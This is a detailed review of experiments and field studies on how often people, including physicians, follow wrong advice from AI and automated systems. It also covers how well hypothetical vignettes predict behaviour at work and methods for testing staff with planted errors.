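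One group of 121 randomly chosen participants worked without AI. The other 238 could consult the chatbot GPT-4o on the same screen as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

When the chatbot was set to give a wrong answer, people consulted it on 52.8% of puzzles. Those who consulted it followed the wrong answer 79.8% of the time. Many of them might have made the same mistake alone, because the chatbot's wrong answer was always the one that people find tempting, and participants without AI got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong. Since participants with the chatbot answered each puzzle only once, the researchers couldn't tell whom it had misled.

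The 79.8% also excludes people who chose not to ask the AI, and they may differ from those who did. Suppose that of 100 people facing a puzzle, half know how to solve it and never consult the AI, while the other half are unsure and always do.

| | Right answers with no AI | Right answers when a wrong AI is available |
|---|---|---|
| **50 confident people, who never ask** | 45 | 45 |
| **50 unsure people, who always ask** | 10 | 5 |
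| **All 100 people** | 55 | 50 |

When the AI is available, 90% of the people who don't ask it get the puzzle right, compared with 10% of those who do. Asking accounts for only 10 points of this 80-point gap, because it lowers the unsure people's accuracy from 20% to 10%. The other 70 points are the difference in accuracy between the two groups without the AI.

Random assignment avoids this selection problem because researchers can compare everyone who had access to the AI, whether or not they used it, with everyone who didn't. In the example, access lowers accuracy by five points. Half the people with access asked the AI, and it can't have affected the others, so it must have lowered accuracy by an average of 10 points among those who asked.

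The same calculation works for Shaw and Nave's results. Participants without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 31.5% when it was set to be wrong and 71.0% when it was set to be right. Dividing each group's difference from the no-AI group by the share of puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot suggests that consulting it lowered accuracy by about 27 points when it was wrong and raised accuracy by about 46 points when it was right. These estimates assume that the chatbot had no effect on puzzles where people didn't consult it. That could be false if, for example, using it on one puzzle made people think less carefully about the next.

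In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, with 485 people, frequent users with no time limit, who consulted the chatbot at least twice, solved 20.4% of the puzzles on which it was wrong. Participants with no time limit who consulted it once or never solved about half of all their puzzles. This gap can't be attributed entirely to the chatbot, because the frequent users also trusted AI more and reported enjoying hard thinking less. But the two groups did equally well on a short intelligence test, so general ability probably doesn't explain the gap.

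The risk from an optional chatbot depends on how often people consult it and how often they follow its answers. In the first experiment, people consulted the chatbot and followed its wrong answer on about 42% of the puzzles where it was set to be wrong. When they did consult it on those puzzles, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of the risk if an employer instead displays the AI's answer on every screen. People who would not have asked will then see the answer too, and they may be harder to mislead.

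Studies 3 and 4 by Marcoccia and colleagues give a rough idea of the effect of showing the AI's answer automatically. Without payments, people with AI got 11% of the questions right when they had to request its answer and 7% when it appeared automatically. With payments, the figures were 16% and 14%. These differences are small, but most people in Study 3 already requested the AI's answer, so automatic display could not change much. The two studies also used different participants, who were not randomly assigned to one study or the other.

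### Rewards with feedback

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people recruited online, one group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. The other group received neither rewards nor feedback. Every participant worked on one puzzle without the chatbot, as a comparison with no advice.

| | No rewards or feedback | Rewards and feedback |
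|---|---|---|
| **Wrong advice followed, when people asked** | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| **Right advice followed, when people asked** | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| **Puzzles solved, AI wrong** | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| **Puzzles solved, no AI** | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| **Puzzles solved, AI right** | 68.5% | 81.0% |

People with rewards and feedback followed wrong advice less often and right advice slightly more often, so they were not just more suspicious of advice in general. Their d′, a signal detection measure of how well they distinguished right advice from wrong, rose from about 0.3 to 1.2. Some of that increase probably came from people getting better at solving the puzzles on their own, which also raises d′.

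People given rewards and feedback followed wrong AI advice much less often, but these results give no sign that the advice harmed their performance less. Without rewards and feedback, the share of puzzles people solved was about 12 percentage points lower when the AI was wrong than when they had no AI. With rewards and feedback, it was about 19 points lower. The difference between these two drops could easily be due to chance, because each person attempted only one puzzle without AI.

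These two findings are compatible. Without rewards, many of the people who followed wrong advice would have got the puzzle wrong anyway, so the advice didn't lower their scores. With rewards, more people could have solved the puzzle alone, so each wrong answer they accepted was more likely to replace a right one. A study that reports only how often people follow wrong advice can therefore overstate how much incentives help.

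The experiment can't separate the effect of the rewards from that of the feedback, but other results suggest that feedback mattered. Payments without feedback had only a modest effect in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments. Jones and colleagues gave students feedback without paying for accuracy, and the students became much warier of an assistant that had always been wrong. The tasks also differed. A motivated person can work out the answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle with a minute's arithmetic, but she can't work out the colour of a turtle in a film she hasn't seen.

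Work also involves deadlines, which Shaw and Nave tested in their second experiment. When people asked the AI for help and it gave a wrong answer, they followed it 72.3% of the time with a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle and 74.6% of the time with no limit. Time pressure lowered accuracy without AI from 46.9% to 32.6%, so correct help became more valuable, but the deadline didn't clearly make people more willing to accept wrong help. Choudhury and colleagues found a similar pattern with nurses and physicians.

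### Whether people check when they can

Instead of just accepting or rejecting an answer, people with real tools can look it up, ask a follow-up question or consult someone else. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed the evidence on whether people do this. They focused mainly on AI systems that speak for an organisation, such as an airline's customer-service chatbot, but found few direct studies of these and drew mostly on related experiments.

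Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. Someone may doubt a chatbot's account of an airline's refund policy but book the ticket anyway. Someone else may look up the policy, misread it and feel reassured. All 18 studies in their summary table examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined doubt. So in most experiments, researchers know that people accepted a wrong answer but not whether they tried to verify it.

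The review suggests that people catch more errors when checking is easy. Citations and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong answers. Explanations without sources made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, perhaps because an explained answer seems complete. Telling people where a particular AI tends to fail also helped them detect errors, but the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes had no clear effect on whether medical students took its diagnostic advice.

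A general warning did help Vicente and Matute's participants, but they could check the AI by looking at a picture again. A medical student with a difficult diagnosis may have no quick way to check.

People who hesitate over AI advice may still follow it. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which 77 people answered quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips with a language model into which researchers had inserted plausible false information. The people who relied most on the model often copied whole paragraphs, skipped reading the task properly and sometimes accepted false information after hesitating over it. The final answers alone would not have shown this, but the researchers had also recorded what people did on screen.

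People using a real chatbot also have to ask it the right question. Blanchard and colleagues cite a randomised study in which 1,298 laypeople tried to work out what was wrong in medical scenarios. Some used a chatbot, while a control group used its usual sources of information. The chatbots named relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when working alone, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. Experiments that show everyone the same prepared advice leave out this source of failure. They may give a good estimate of how people respond to a wrong answer but a poor one of how well people do with the tool.

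### Physicians and laypeople on the same task

Most studies of reliance use novices, so it matters whether professionals behave differently. Comparing them requires a task both groups can do. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025), in *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources*, asked laypeople to imagine that they were doctors treating an invented disease with an untested drug. The participants saw 60 fictional patients one at a time, decided whether to treat each one, and then learned whether the patient had recovered. A classification system had labelled half the patients as more sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive.

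The labels were wrong. In one experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. In another, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the drug was useless. At the end, participants rated the drug's effectiveness for each kind of patient from 0 to 100. The researchers defined the correct rating as the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 for the working drug and 0 for the useless one.

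In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave a similar task to people who said they were physicians and told them that an AI had classified the patients. They assigned 105 participants to the working drug and 118 to the useless one.

| | Patients labelled more sensitive | Patients labelled less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| **Working drug: patients treated** | 89.3% | 55.7% |
| **Working drug: average rating (correct: 50)** | 69.5 | 51.0 |
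| **Useless drug: patients treated** | 78.3% | 36.8% |
| **Useless drug: average rating (correct: 0)** | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The physicians treated patients according to the labels, even though they saw the outcome for every patient. With the working drug, this would have harmed patients. The average physician left about 13 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated, and six or seven of those would have recovered with the drug but not without it.

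This feedback is much weaker than in Jones and colleagues' or Shaw and Nave's experiments, where people learned whether each answer was right. One recovery doesn't show that a label is wrong, so the physicians had to keep track of dozens of outcomes and compare the recovery rates of treated and untreated patients under each label. A physician who believed the AI and rarely treated "less sensitive" patients also saw few cases that could have changed her mind. Doctors at work usually have to learn from this kind of evidence.

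The effectiveness ratings are harder to interpret. The average ratings for "more sensitive" patients were 69.5 and 67.6, close to the 70% of treated patients who recovered. Some physicians may have reported that percentage without comparing it with recovery among untreated patients. If so, their ratings of the useless drug reflect a different idea of effectiveness as well as a failure to learn. But this can't explain why physicians rated the drug lower for "less sensitive" patients, who recovered just as often when treated.

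The laypeople also rated both drugs as more effective for "more sensitive" patients, so medical training did not keep physicians from making this mistake. The experiments differed in several ways, so we can't tell which group the labels influenced more.

| | Laypeople (2025) | Physicians (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 99 internet users and 170 psychology students | 105 and 118 self-described physicians |
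| **Source of the labels** | A classification system, not described as AI | An AI |
| **Budget for the drug** | Scarce for some, abundant for others | Not varied |
| **Working drug: fewer "less sensitive" patients treated?** | Clearly only when the budget was scarce | Yes |
| **Useless drug: fewer "less sensitive" patients treated?** | Yes, with either budget | Yes |

Laypeople with a large budget treated both kinds of patient about equally often when the drug worked. The physicians did not, although nobody had told them the drug was scarce. Physicians may have deferred to the labels more than laypeople did, the mention of AI may have made the labels more persuasive, or the large budget may have encouraged laypeople to treat everyone. An experiment that randomly varied the source of the labels and gave both groups the same instructions could distinguish these explanations.

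Physicians may have had good reasons to follow the classification. Vinas and colleagues note that doctors learn to follow tested protocols and not to overrule them lightly, and the physicians weren't told whether this AI had been tested. The disease and drug were also invented, so the physicians couldn't use most of their medical knowledge. The experiment therefore tests how well people with medical training learn from a series of outcomes.

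Professional knowledge can help when the task allows people to use it. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram study, the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more often than the others, but still less than half the time. A professional sample is informative about professional judgement only if the profession teaches people to recognise the evidence against the wrong advice.

As in several earlier experiments, the physicians' opinion of the AI poorly predicted their behaviour. After the working-drug task, they rated its reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, and those who rated it higher did not clearly follow its labels more. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle task, by contrast, people who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more and followed more of its wrong answers. Nobody has shown why the results differ, but the physicians rated a system they had just used, whereas the trust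 questionnaire may have measured a more general attitude.

### Which way an ordinary online study is likely to be wrong

An online study without rewards or feedback probably overstates how often motivated people follow wrong advice. The overstatement seems small compared with settings where people receive only small payments and never learn the right answers, and larger compared with settings where they also get prompt feedback. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, rewards and feedback together lowered the rate of following wrong advice by about 22 percentage points. Applying that reduction to a hospital would be a mistake, because feedback there is slow and the right answer is often uncertain.

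A study that shows the AI's advice to every participant will also overstate the effect of an AI that people can choose not to consult. If only half of them consult it, the average loss from its errors might be about half as large, but only if those who consult it are as easily misled as everyone else.

For professional participants, even the direction of the effect depends on the task. In some image-reading experiments, wrong advice influenced experienced participants less, while the physicians in the invented-drug study made much the same mistakes as laypeople. Researchers also can't just add these adjustments together. For example, professionals may consult an AI less on easy cases, so the cases they do ask about could be those where their expertise helps least.

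## How well do hypothetical cases predict behaviour at work?

Yan's trainee teachers resisted wrong advice better when they recorded their own judgement before seeing it, which nearly doubled the odds of a correct answer. A school that wants its teachers to do the same needs to know whether answering first makes any difference in daily work, whether it helps or harms, and whether the effect is as large as in the experiment. These questions concern the existence, direction and size of an effect, and the same experiment may provide much better evidence on one of them than on another.

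A randomised vignette experiment gives good reason to think that an effect exists wherever similar people face a similar choice. It gives some reason to expect an effect in the same direction at work, especially if experiments on different tasks agree. Fogliato and colleagues' veterinary radiologists also followed wrong advice less often when they answered before seeing it. But the size of an effect depends on details such as how hard the errors are to spot and how busy people are, so a vignette experiment can't establish the size of the effect at work unless someone has compared vignette responses with actual behaviour. Researchers have often made such comparisons for medical vignettes in general, but hardly ever for AI advice.

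### Doctors on paper and doctors with patients

Researchers can test whether vignettes predict what doctors do in the clinic by presenting the same case in both settings. In the clinic, the case is played by a standardised patient, an actor with rehearsed symptoms who arrives unannounced and later reports what the doctor did. The physician John Peabody and colleagues made this comparison with 20 doctors at two clinics for American veterans in *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000). They scored the share of recommended steps that each doctor completed, such as asking about a symptom or ordering a test. A second study, *Measuring the Quality of Physician Practice by Using Clinical Vignettes*, covered four sites. It included 116 doctors, according to a UCSF news release, *Study finds computer "vignette" to be effective new way to measure quality* (2004).

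In both studies, doctors scored about five points lower on the vignettes than with the actors, so they did slightly more in practice than their vignette answers indicated. Scores based on the medical records of the actors' visits were about ten points too low.

*Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China* (Sylvia, Xue and colleagues, 2017) reports a large gap in the opposite direction. The researchers sent actors posing as patients with a lasting cough and a fever to 274 doctors. They counted 41% of the doctors as correct, because these doctors referred the patient or recommended a chest X-ray or a sputum test. The share was 45 percentage points higher when the researchers presented the same case as an announced test. The share of doctors who prescribed unnecessary antibiotics was 24 points higher with the actors than in the test. *Lessons on the quality of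 tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* describes a similar comparison in Delhi, where the share of doctors who recommended an X-ray or sputum test was 62 points higher for the hypothetical case than with the actors.

Researchers call this the know-do gap, because the doctors know the right step but often don't take it. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* describes it as a regular finding in most studies of this kind. But *The know-do gap in sick child care in Ethiopia* reports only a small average difference, and about a third of the health workers did better with real children than on the test. In *What do health workers in Timor-Leste want, know and do*, whether health workers did better on the test or in practice depended on which part of the visit researchers scored.

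| Place | What researchers scored | On paper or in a test | With patients or actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States (2000)** | Recommended steps | 71% | 76% |
| **United States (2004)** | Recommended steps | 68% | 73% |
| **Rural China** | Suspected tuberculosis handled correctly | about 86% | 41% |
| **Ethiopia** | Recommended steps for a sick child | 39% | 34% |
| **Timor-Leste** | Asking about the patient's history | 65% | 54% |
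| **Timor-Leste** | Appropriate treatment | 59% | 74% |

Fear of an undercover visit can't explain the contrast between the United States and China, because doctors in both countries had agreed to receive an actor at some unknown time. A more likely reason is that the right step took the Chinese doctors no effort in the test, where the patient answered every question and complied with every instruction. In a real clinic, ordering an X-ray takes time and perhaps some persuasion. Sylvia and colleagues also mention that China's health system had long tied doctors' incentives to drug sales, which could help explain the antibiotics.

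Other gaps may come from the vignettes themselves. The Ethiopian test began by telling health workers that the child had a fever, so they had less reason to ask about symptoms and may have lost marks for not asking. In Timor-Leste, the written cases were probably harder than the patients the researchers happened to observe.

The Chinese result matters most for AI advice, because people usually catch a wrong recommendation by taking an extra step, such as opening an image or looking up a dose. If they take more of these steps when they know researchers are testing them, vignette experiments will underestimate how often they follow wrong advice at work.

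Differences between vignettes and real work affect comparisons less than they affect estimates of overall performance. Suppose doctors catch 50% of an AI's errors in a vignette experiment, and 60% if they have read a warning. If both rates are 20 points lower at work, the warning still helps by 10 points. But if busy doctors stop noticing the warning after a week, the benefit disappears. So even if vignettes measure doctors' general performance well, that isn't enough to show that a warning will work in a hospital.

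Vignettes are also a poor way to identify which workers will make mistakes. In Ethiopia, health workers' vignette scores had little relation to how well they treated real children, so the nurses who miss planted errors in a written test may not be the ones who miss real errors on the ward.

### Surveys that matched real decisions

Some hypothetical cases have predicted real decisions much better. In *Assessing Complex Emergency Management with Clinical Case-Vignettes*, Rousseau, Rozenberg and Ravaud (2015) studied severe bleeding after childbirth. Thirty French obstetricians each read four vignettes based on real patients' files. Two described patients the obstetrician had treated at least a year earlier, and two described colleagues' patients. The researchers changed identifying details and did not tell the obstetricians where the cases came from.

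The final treatment that obstetricians chose on paper matched the real one in 82% of their own cases and 48% of their colleagues' cases. The vignettes therefore captured something about how each obstetrician practised, not just a textbook answer that all of them would give. Memory doesn't seem to explain the match, because when asked to pick out their own two cases, the 29 obstetricians who picked two were right 28 times out of 58, no better than guessing.

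In five cases, an obstetrician had removed the patient's womb at once in real life but chose to try other treatments first in the vignette. Rousseau and colleagues point out that a vignette can't fully reproduce the urgency and stress of heavy bleeding. They also suspect that some participants gave the answer that guidelines recommend.

*Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared survey answers with real votes. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities used secret ballots to decide which immigrants would become citizens, and each voter received a leaflet describing the applicants. In 2014, the researchers asked 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities to judge invented applicants, described by nearly the same characteristics as in the leaflets. The comparison included only respondents aged 30 or over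 who said they had voted in such ballots.

In the real ballots, voters rejected applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia 15 to 19 percentage points more often than similar applicants from the Netherlands. Sex, age and years in Switzerland made almost no difference. The most accurate version of the survey gave estimates within two percentage points of the real effects on average, although more than ten years had passed since the ballots and people might have hidden their prejudices from a researcher.

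That version showed two applicants side by side in a table. Another version, with a short paragraph about one applicant, looked more like the real leaflets but matched the votes less closely. So making a vignette look realistic doesn't guarantee the best prediction. Hainmueller and colleagues suggest that comparing two applicants may make people pay more attention.

The Swiss survey probably predicted behaviour so well because the real decision was much like a vignette. Voters read a short description and answered yes or no, and the researchers knew exactly what voters had read. At work, the Chinese doctors had to ask questions, decide which tests were worth the effort and deal with a patient in person. The hypothetical case removed most of that effort.

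If this explanation is right, vignettes should predict reliance on AI best for people who make quick decisions from information on a screen. A radiologist who reads screening mammograms with an AI's suggestion beside each one is in a fairly similar position to the Swiss voter. A ward nurse who has to leave the computer and examine the patient to find out that the AI is wrong is more like the Chinese doctor. But neither Hainmueller and colleagues nor Rousseau and colleagues gave anyone advice, so neither team tested this inference about AI.

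### What changes when people use an AI at work

The table lists differences between a typical vignette experiment and a workplace. The last column shows how each difference probably affects the share of the AI's errors that people follow. These entries are reasoned guesses, since researchers have measured few of the differences directly.

| Difference | At work | Share of errors followed at work |
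|---|---|---|
| **Being observed** | Nobody seems to be testing the user | Higher |
| **Error rate** | The AI is usually wrong less often | Higher, if a good record makes people check less |
| **Familiarity** | People may have used the AI for months | Lower if they have learned its weak spots, higher if they have stopped checking |
| **Time pressure** | Other patients or tasks are waiting | Probably higher |
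| **Fatigue** | Some errors come at the end of a long shift | Probably higher |
| **Accountability** | The user may have to defend the decision | Unclear |
| **Access to the patient or file** | More evidence exists, but finding it takes effort | Lower if people look, higher if they don't |
| **Colleagues** | Someone else may check the decision | Possibly higher for the first person, but fewer errors reach the patient |

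When an AI makes fewer errors, people meet fewer of them but often follow a larger share. Suppose half of the advice in an experiment is wrong and people follow 40% of the errors. In 1,000 cases, they would accept 200 wrong recommendations. If the AI they use at work is wrong only 5% of the time and they follow 60% of its errors, they would accept 30 in the same number of cases. The experiment would then understate the share of errors people follow at work and greatly overstate the number they accept.

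Neither Choudhury and colleagues nor Shaw and Nave found that deadlines clearly made people follow more wrong advice. But their participants worked for less than a day, and a 30-second deadline differs from the pressure of a waiting room full of patients. Sánchez notes that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads, which vignette experiments usually leave out.

The effect of accountability probably depends on the workplace. If a hospital asks doctors to justify every decision to reject the AI's advice but never asks why they followed it, following the advice is safer for the doctor. Doctors have more reason to check the advice if the hospital reviews harmful decisions whether or not the AI recommended them.

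Access to a real patient can change both the AI's advice and the user's ability to judge it. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review, describes an experiment in which 20 people scanned the same five patients with ultrasound, using an AI that assessed lumps in the thyroid gland. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who held the probe, because its angle and pressure affect the image the AI receives. The operators' recommendations about biopsies were right 69.8% of the time before they saw the AI's answer and 69.2% afterwards. Five patients are too few to show how well the AI works in general. But a vignette experiment in which everyone sees the same finished image can't include cases where a user causes the AI's mistake by scanning badly and then fails to notice it.

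### Wrong heart readings that doctors accepted

The best field evidence on wrong automated advice comes from a much older technology, the electrocardiogram (ECG) machine, which records the heart's electrical activity. Most of these machines also print a suggested diagnosis, which a doctor is supposed to check. Researchers can collect old recordings, have experts reread them and look up what the doctor did whenever the machine was wrong.

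*Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bogun, Anh and colleagues, 2004) covers 1,085 patients whose ECGs a computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation. The label was wrong for 382 of them. Doctors failed to correct the error for 92 patients, and 39 received inappropriate treatment.

*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) examined six months of ECGs from 31 Swedish health centres. The computer reported atrial fibrillation or flutter, a related disorder, in 988 patients and was wrong in 89 of them. The researchers found the doctor's own interpretation for 77 of these, and in 36 the doctor had accepted the error. Twelve patients started taking blood thinners they did not need. These drugs raise the risk of bleeding, but none of the twelve had a major bleed.

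Lindow et al. also cite a hospital study by Bae et al. and an experiment in which Hillson et al. (1995) gave primary care doctors simulated cases that included two wrong computer readings. These results allow a rough comparison between hypothetical cases and practice for the same kind of advice.

| Study | Setting | Wrong readings left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| **Bae and colleagues** | Hospital | 15% |
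| **Bogun and colleagues** | Hospital | 24% |
| **Lindow and colleagues** | Primary care | 47% |
| **Hillson and colleagues** | Simulated cases, primary care doctors | 76% for one reading, 90% for the other |

Doctors let wrong readings stand both in the simulated cases and in practice, so the experiment correctly predicted that the problem exists. It would have been a poor guide to the size of the problem, because the simulated figures are much higher than the Swedish ones. The know-do gap would suggest the opposite, since it implies that doctors are more careful in a test. However, Hillson and colleagues used only two wrong readings, which may have been unusually hard to spot, and the software and the doctors' training differed between the two settings. The comparison therefore can't show that simulated cases generally exaggerate overreliance.

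The field studies, unlike experiments, cannot show how often doctors who accepted a computer's wrong reading would have misread the ECG anyway. Lindow and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Tsai and colleagues, in which hospital doctors in training read ECGs with and without a computer's suggestion. On the ECGs that the computer got wrong, the doctors were right 57% of the time without its suggestion and 48% with it. The suggestion therefore did harm, but the doctors would probably have made most of their mistakes without it. If the Swedish doctors were similar, they would have made some of the 36 errors they accepted even without the computer.

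Both field studies also began with patients whom the computer had flagged, so they could not include anyone whose illness it had missed. *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram*, by a Japanese task force, mentions several people whose atrial fibrillation went untreated for years because the computer had classified their heart rhythm as normal. Finding such cases systematically would require experts to reread thousands of apparently normal ECGs.

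The Swedish study shows how colleagues can limit the damage. In nine cases, the primary care doctor asked a cardiologist to look at the ECG, and the cardiologist corrected the computer's reading every time. Five of the 12 patients who had started blood thinners by mistake later received the right diagnosis at a follow-up or from the clinic that supervises such treatment. An experiment that stops at the first doctor's answer misses these corrections. Still, the doctors who asked a cardiologist may already have suspected an error, and no cardiologist reviewed the cases that nobody doubted.

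### Why there is so little evidence on current AI

Few published studies record what staff did when an AI in routine use was wrong. Sánchez searched four medical databases in July and August 2026 and based the main findings of his review on nine studies. The three that measured how clinicians responded to wrong AI output were all experiments. The studies in real care addressed other questions. The largest, a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, found that radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. This is strong evidence that the AI helped overall, but the detection rates don't show how often radiologists followed its mistakes. Sánchez selected studies by judgement rather than including all he found, so he may have left out some field studies.

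According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, nobody has yet given sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans, deliberately wrong AI suggestions while they were scanning a patient.

Hospitals often record when staff override an AI, but an override rate has the same weakness as an agreement rate. Staff who reject advice mainly when it is wrong can have the same override rate as staff who reject good and bad advice alike, and telling them apart requires knowing which recommendations were wrong.

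Often nobody knows how well hypothetical cases predict behaviour at work, because it is hard to tell when staff have wrongly followed an AI's advice. If a doctor follows an AI's advice against a biopsy, a missed cancer may not come to light for years, whereas if the doctor overrides the AI and orders one, the result arrives within days. Hospitals therefore learn more about the AI's errors when staff reject its advice than when they follow it, which makes staff look better at catching errors than they are.

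A click also doesn't show what the doctor thought. A doctor may accept a recommendation just to clear it from the screen and then treat the patient differently, or override it because the patient refused the treatment. Written notes don't fully solve this. According to UCSF, Peabody and colleagues found in a separate study that medical records were inaccurate 43% of the time as a measure of whether doctors had made the right diagnosis.

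The measured influence of AI advice also depends on which decision the hospital records. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues found that when the AI's risk estimate was wrong, residents who classified a breast lesion correctly still chose the next step that matched the AI's mistake in 19.4% of cases. A hospital that stored only the classifications would have missed this influence.

*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends that hospitals record the doctor's first decision, the AI's advice and the final decision. Experts could then review a random sample of cases, including those in which the doctor and the AI agreed, to estimate how often doctors changed right answers to wrong ones. However, asking doctors for a first decision may itself make them rely less on the AI.

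### Planting errors closer to real work

Researchers can also make experiments more like work without putting patients at risk, for example by simulating the whole consultation. In *Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality*, Aung, Montagu and colleagues (2012) tested 20 medical practitioners in rural Myanmar with an actor who played a mother and carried a life-size doll of a five-year-old boy. Each practitioner examined the doll, asked questions and received simulated test results while an observer kept score.

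The practitioners averaged 45.5 points out of 61 with the doll and 46.8 with a real child who had a fever. However, they asked the actor much less about earlier malaria medicines, scoring 0.3 out of 5 compared with 1.55 for real families. The observer was also in the room for the real consultations, so the similar totals show that practitioners treat a doll much like a real child when someone is watching, but not whether they do so when unobserved.

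Researchers could add an AI with planted errors to such a simulation, or to visits by unannounced actors. If the AI gives wrong advice about an actor, the doctor responds much as they normally would and no patient receives the wrong treatment. Sylvia and colleagues' safeguards would still apply. Their doctors had agreed to a visit at some point in the next six months, and the actors had learned how to avoid invasive tests. But an actor can't fake a tumour on a scan, and in *Methods to improve quality performance at scale in lower- and middle-income countries*, Fritsche and Peabody (2018) note that actors can simulate only a limited range of conditions.

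For scans and written records, researchers can replay old cases. They can run the AI on past patients whose diagnosis is now certain, choose cases in which it was wrong, and show doctors the original file with the AI's advice. The errors are then real, and the confirmed diagnosis is a better standard than an expert's opinion. Researchers need to remove identifying details and keep the old cases out of any system in which a doctor's answer could trigger treatment. However, the doctor can't ask a past patient a new question, and files are often incomplete. Rousseau and colleagues had to drop 22 of the 90 files they reviewed because information was missing.

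Planting errors in people's everyday work comes closest to testing them under normal conditions. Airports do this with security staff through threat image projection, in which software occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. After the screener reports the object or lets the bag through, the software reveals that the threat was artificial. This prevents a needless search and lets the screener check the bag again without the added image. The method tests whether people notice a threat, but hospitals could adapt it to test whether staff follow bad advice.

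A hospital could slip an old mammogram with a known diagnosis and a wrong AI suggestion into a radiologist's daily list. No patient would be waiting for the result, and the radiologist would treat it like any other image. Planting a wrong suggestion in a current patient's file is far riskier. At a minimum, another specialist would have to settle the diagnosis beforehand, and the software would have to block any order based on the planted advice and reveal the error at once. An ethics committee would also have to decide whether patients must consent.

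With either method, staff should know in advance that some cases are tests, but not which ones. The hospital should limit the number of test cases, because each takes time from real patients, and should stop if they cause delays. It should also keep individual results from managers who decide on pay or promotion, or staff may focus on spotting the tests.

Revealing each error immediately protects patients, but the feedback may make radiologists warier, as it did the students in Jones and colleagues' study. Researchers would therefore need to recruit many participants and show each of them only a few planted errors.
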